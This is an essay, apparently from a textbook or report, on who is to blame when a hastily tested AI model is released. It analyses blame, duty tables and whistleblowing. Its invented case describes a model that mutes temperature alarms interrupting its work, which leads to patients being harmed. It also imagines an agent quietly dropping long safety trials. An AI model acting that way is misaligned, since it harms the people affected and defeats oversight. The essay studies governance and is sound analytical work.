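The company in this case builds a model that can run equipment unattended for days. Its release tests normally take three weeks and include five ten-day trials run in parallel. When a rival announces a similar model, the chief executive cuts the tests to one week, which leaves no time for those trials. The company releases the model, and a hospital group uses it to manage refrigerated medicines. On the ninth day, the model mutes some temperature alarms that keep interrupting its work. A refrigerator fails, and eleven patients fall seriously ill after nurses give them spoiled insulin.

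Afterwards the company runs the long trial ten times, and the model mutes alarms in four of them. At that rate, the five long trials it skipped would have had about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6^5) of revealing the fault at least once. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the company very probably missed the fault because it used shorter tests.

Nobody argued against the cut. Two years earlier, an engineer had delayed a release for four days over a doubt that proved groundless. The chief executive made fun of him at a staff meeting, and the engineer later missed a promotion. Since then, staff had kept their doubts to themselves.

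| | Authority | Knowledge | Contribution | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Can delay a release, sets the chief executive's bonus | Had a one-page note saying that testing was complete | Tied the bonus to release dates | Ask what the tests had left out |
| Chief executive | Sets the budget and schedule, decides on release | Knew the tests were two-thirds shorter, but not what they had lost | Cut the tests, taught staff not to object | Delay the release, or switch off unattended use |
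| Head of safety | Advises on release but cannot stop it | Knew the ten-day trials had gone | Called the risk "manageable" although she doubted it | Give her real opinion, and tell the board |
| Evaluation lead, who runs the tests | Chooses which tests fit the schedule | Knew that earlier models had misbehaved mostly in long trials | Reported the testing as complete | List the missing trials in the report |
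| Junior engineer | None over tests or release | Saw the model mute one alarm in a short trial | Told nobody | Send the evaluation lead a note, at some risk to his career |
| The company | All these powers, through its staff | All these facts, scattered among its staff | Released the model, rewarded speed | Require every test report to list what nobody tested |

### Who is to blame

A collectivist would blame the company as well as some of its members. The company had procedures for judging whether the model was safe, and its staff knew enough between them to see the danger. It also punished delay, which showed its real attitude to safety, regardless of its written policies.

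An individualist would accept these facts and attribute each one to a person. The directors paid for speed, the chief executive cut the tests and humiliated the engineer, and the evaluation lead called the tests complete. Once they have answered for what they did, an individualist sees no guilt left for the company. Lewis would also acquit the chief executive if she sincerely thought a week was enough, whereas Thompson would ask whether she should have known better.

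Someone who grades responsibility by authority would put the chief executive first, because she decided on the cut and could have reversed it with one message. The directors had more formal power but knew less. Their ignorance is a poor excuse, since they might have learned of the problem by asking one question. The head of safety and the evaluation lead are harder to rank, because the head of safety held the higher post, but the evaluation lead knew more and wrote the misleading report. Counting decisive votes doesn't help to rank these two, because only the chief executive had one. The junior engineer comes last.

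A safety specialist would ask why nobody spoke and trace the silence to the staff meeting. Most new engineers at that company would also have kept quiet, so by Reason's substitution test the junior engineer deserves little blame. The chief executive cannot use the same defence, because investigators should compare her with competent executives elsewhere.

Supporters of named-person rules would look for someone the company had appointed to answer for the safety of its releases. The head of safety had the title but could not stop the release, so she should answer only for her misleading advice. The chief executive and the board are at fault because they gave nobody both the duty to answer for safety and the power to stop a release.

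So the chief executive is to blame on all five views, unless an individualist adopts Lewis's strict standard of knowledge. The junior engineer is not among the most blameworthy on any of them. This agreement depends on what others told the chief executive. If the head of safety had assured her that one week would cover everything important, she would have a much better excuse and the head of safety would have more to answer for.

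The main remaining disagreement is whether the company is guilty in addition to its members. The company can divide up its future duties without settling this question.

### Mapping the duties

Ryan and colleagues, who drew the diagram of duties at Uber, designed their method to find gaps before an accident as well as after one. A team with varied expertise lists the actors, which may be people, institutions or AI systems. It then lists the "occurrences" (here mostly tasks and duties) and the resources people rely on, such as a test report. Labelled lines show who has each duty, who uses each resource and who is subordinate to whom.

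The team then checks each occurrence against a set of guidewords: missing, late, incorrect, insufficient, misassigned, overloaded and duplicated. Safety engineers have long used similar prompts in industrial plants. "Too much", for example, might lead them to ask what happens if someone adds too much of a chemical. In the invented case, "missing" would draw attention to the ten-day trials and "incorrect" to the report that testing was complete. The lines would also show that the head of safety was subordinate to the person whose decisions she was supposed to check.

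Ryan and colleagues tried the method on an AI system they were developing to predict complications of type 2 diabetes. They found they were relying on the doctor to catch many faults that other people might introduce, such as gaps in the training data, and that this could overload her. They therefore proposed that the developers take on extra tasks, including checking the data and the software tools. These results are useful, but the researchers were reviewing their own system, and no later accident has shown whether they missed anything important.

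A duty can also be unfair even when it is clear who holds it. Porter and colleagues say that a role should suit its context and should not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example is an engineer who must deliver a product on time even if that conflicts with making it safe. The evaluation lead faced a similar conflict, because he had to meet the chief executive's deadline and also vouch for the tests.

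### A table of duties

Companies often record duties in a RACI table. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the columns list the people involved, the rows list the situations, and each cell shows whether a person is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. "Responsible" usually means doing the work, and "accountable" means answering for it. The distinction is useful because a senior person can often delegate the work but still has to answer for it.

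After the accident, the invented company might draft the following table.

| Duty | Holder | Power and means | What the holder can delegate | What stays with the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting incentives | Board | Sets executives' pay and approves bonuses | Calculating the bonuses | Choosing what to reward |
| Funding tests | Chief executive | Controls money, computing power and the schedule | Planning and running the tests | Providing enough time and money |
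| Stopping a release | Head of safety | Advises the chief executive | Watching the test results | The decision to stop |
| Reporting doubts | Each employee, for what he or she sees. The head of safety must answer every report | A confidential channel and time to use it | Investigating a report | Speaking up, and giving an answer |
| Protecting those who report | One named director | Can inspect pay and promotion records and reverse a dismissal | Interviewing witnesses | Deciding whether a manager retaliated |
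| Repairing the culture | Chief executive | Decides promotions and can change working rules | Surveys and training | How she treats people who bring bad news |

Four of the six duties stay with the board or the chief executive, because only they have the means to fulfil them. An evaluation lead with a budget for one week of tests cannot fund three, and a training department cannot undo the effect of a chief executive who mocks cautious engineers. People lower in the organisation can take on the other two duties, but the leaders still have to find out whether those duties are being fulfilled.

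A company can apply three checks to any table of this kind:

1. Every duty has a holder.
2. Every holder has the power and means to fulfil the duty.
3. No duty belongs only to "everyone".

The draft passes the first check. It also passes the third, but only because the head of safety must answer each report. If the row listed only a duty for all employees to report their doubts, each could leave it to a colleague, and nobody would have to read the reports.

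The draft fails the second check because the head of safety has a duty to stop dangerous releases but can only give advice, as before the accident. The company can correct this by letting her stop any release and allowing only the full board to overrule her, with each director's vote recorded in writing. The board, not the chief executive, should also decide her pay and whether to dismiss her. A deputy should have the same power when she is away. The EU Code of Practice requires less than this.

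With this correction, the chief executive could still have cut the tests to one week, but the head of safety could have refused to release the model until the long trials were over. The chief executive would then have had to persuade the directors, who would have learned what was missing.

The correction has drawbacks. A cautious head of safety may delay a useful product for weeks over a small risk, and the people it would have helped will have to wait. Her veto should not cover urgent repairs to a model already in use. She may also have too much to do, now that she must answer every report. The company would notice this only if it repeated the second check once the table was in use and counted the reports still waiting for an answer.

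### Reporting doubts and protecting people

Some developers have written down parts of these duties. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that "we all play a role" in protecting the company's integrity and mission. It asks them to raise good-faith concerns about AI safety that they have not resolved by talking with colleagues. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it protects employees' rights to raise such issues.

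The policy's definition of retaliation includes subtle behaviour such as deliberately isolating someone who has raised a concern. It excludes honest feedback and performance management, which is reasonable because raising a concern should not protect anyone from criticism of poor work. But a resentful manager can describe almost any punishment as performance management. Someone outside the manager's team therefore has to compare the employee's reviews from before and after they raised the concern, which is why the director in the table needs access to pay and promotion records.

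A policy that starts with ordinary discussion also suits confident people best. The junior engineer in the invented company was afraid of that discussion. He needs a way to report his doubt without arguing with his manager first.

### What a junior employee owes

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that rank has long affected whose concerns are heard. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, safety and similar matters. Several said their own seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered for this work said that more senior people made the decisions and that people "weren't open for scrutinization". One interviewee described encountering the question "Whose job is this?",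 and 11 of the 26 did the work outside their official jobs.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies mostly describe individual advocates improvising, while those from 2023 onwards describe more specialised posts, routine tests and internal audits. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In terms of the three checks, more duties now have a holder, but many holders still lack the means to fulfil them.

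Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies used controlled experiments. The studies are therefore better evidence of how practitioners see their companies than of how often a junior person's objection changes a decision.

Lack of power can also change what people try to do. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023. One interviewee said of their team: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The team made compromises so that colleagues would not ignore it. This approach may be a sensible way to improve many small decisions, but the hospital patients needed someone who could stop the release.

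The same person described engineers who thought they were not responsible for what others did with their products. Wang and colleagues also found that executives had some, but not complete, power to raise the priority of this work. One chief executive had taken it up after being inspired at an academic conference. A company should not have to rely on such luck, which is a reason to put the duty in writing.

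Factors other than rank may affect who notices a problem. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often and felt more able to act on them. But the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, so the effects of sex, race and region are hard to separate. Practitioners in general often lacked the support they needed to deal with their concerns.

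The junior engineer had little power, but he had expert knowledge, which brings its own duties. Few people outside the company could have known that a muted alarm in a short trial might be a warning about longer ones. Someone with that knowledge should make a reasonable effort to look for harmful side effects, even if no manager has asked for it. Experts should also demand stronger evidence before calling something safe when a mistake would do more harm. By this standard, the evaluation lead's use of the word "complete" was a serious fault in a report on a model that manages medicines, though it might have been a minor exaggeration about one that suggests recipes.

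Expertise does not give engineers the right to decide which risks the public should accept. Their main duty is therefore to inform the people who decide, in terms those people can understand. A single engineer may also know too little to foresee a harm that the profession could foresee if its members shared what they know. On Collins's account, a group can have a duty only if it has a procedure for making decisions, and AI engineers have no common body that decides for them all. Until they have one, it is safer to say that each engineer, rather than the profession, has a duty to share findings.

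The junior engineer therefore owed the company a short note saying what he saw, when he saw it and which test might settle the matter. If nobody answered, he should have tried the head of safety. He did not have to resign or make sure the trials took place. His fear for his career partly excuses his silence, though less than it would if the likely harm had been trivial. If the company had given him a safe way to report and had a record of answering reports, he would have had very little excuse.

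Some people would give junior staff more power than this. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups recommended that people at many levels be able to veto AI systems, from individual employees, with whistleblower protection, to investors and board members. They wanted nobody to be able to overrule a veto.

Giving every employee a literal veto would be impractical. In a company of 900 people, if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistakenly blocking a given release, somebody would block it about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^900). It would be better to let any employee require the head of safety to review a doubt before release, and let her decide whether to stop the release.

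An AI system might also speak for someone who is afraid to speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI systems that offered counterarguments or helped junior members express their views. One senior participant noticed that a junior colleague spoke up more once the AI seemed to be on the junior's side. But participants worried about who would be responsible if the AI's arguments influenced the outcome, and whether it was conveying their views accurately.

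### When AI agents do the work

The same worry arises when AI agents take over part of somebody's job. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) studied how software engineers divide work between themselves and AI. Four junior and five senior engineers in the study raised concerns about who answers for code that an AI has written.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. On this view, a company that gives its release tests to AI agents has delegated only the work, and the evaluation lead still has to answer for the tests even if agents run all of them. If the company abolishes that post, the duty passes to whoever decided to abolish it.

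He must also still be able to fulfil that duty. Suppose forty agents each write one test report a day, and a person needs fifteen minutes to check a report properly. Checking a five-day week's reports would take fifty hours, before he did any other work. The table of duties would look the same, but it would now fail the second check. The company would have to hire more people to check the reports, or slow the testing to a rate that people can keep up with. Otherwise, he would be blamed for faults he had no time to find.

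Replacing people with agents may also remove the safeguard that Köbis and colleagues found in subordinates who are willing to refuse. An evaluation lead told to fit three weeks of tests into one can object. An agent told the same thing might drop the long trials without objecting, so its instructions should require it to send the head of safety a list of every test it leaves out.

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what happens to the company's own responsibility as AI agents fill more of its posts. He accepts that a company can be a group agent and can understand moral matters through its human members. We do not think a dog is guilty when it dirties a carpet, because it cannot understand such matters, and he notes that many writers think the same of current AI systems. A company with some human members would still have this understanding,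 but he argues that it deserves blame for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. That requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

One could try to avoid the problem by blaming only the human members as a group. Storrs-Fox replies that they may not form a group agent of their own, any more than a company's left-handed employees do. The human members may have no shared aims or procedures apart from those of the whole company.

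A company that removes people from its dangerous decisions could be to blame for removing them, because people would have made that choice. This is so even if the company is not to blame for what the agents do next, as his view seems to imply. The individuals who made the choice could be to blame as well.

Storrs-Fox does not say exactly which posts people must fill. The invented case suggests that someone who only clicks "approve" on an agent's report does not play an appropriate part, because she would approve a bad report as readily as a good one. At a minimum, a person should set the limits of the tests, understand what the agents left out and have the power to stop the release. The table should name that person and list the agents among her means of doing the job.
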